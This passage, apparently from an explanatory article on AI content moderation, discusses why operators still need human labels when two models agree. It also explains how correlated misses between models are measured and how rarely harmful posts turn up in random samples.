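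An operator therefore needs people to check some of the items the models agree on. Kohli cites a proof by Dorner and colleagues that using a model as a judge can't cut the number of human labels needed by more than half if the judge is no more capable than the model it evaluates.

Human labels also let the operator measure r. If two models each miss 20% of 200 posts known to be harmful, about eight shared misses would suggest that their errors are independent, and about 27 would mean r is close to 0.6. At a base rate of 0.3%, however, staff would have to read about 67,000 random posts to find 200 harmful ones. User reports would supply harmful posts much faster, but would leave out those that neither the models nor the users noticed.
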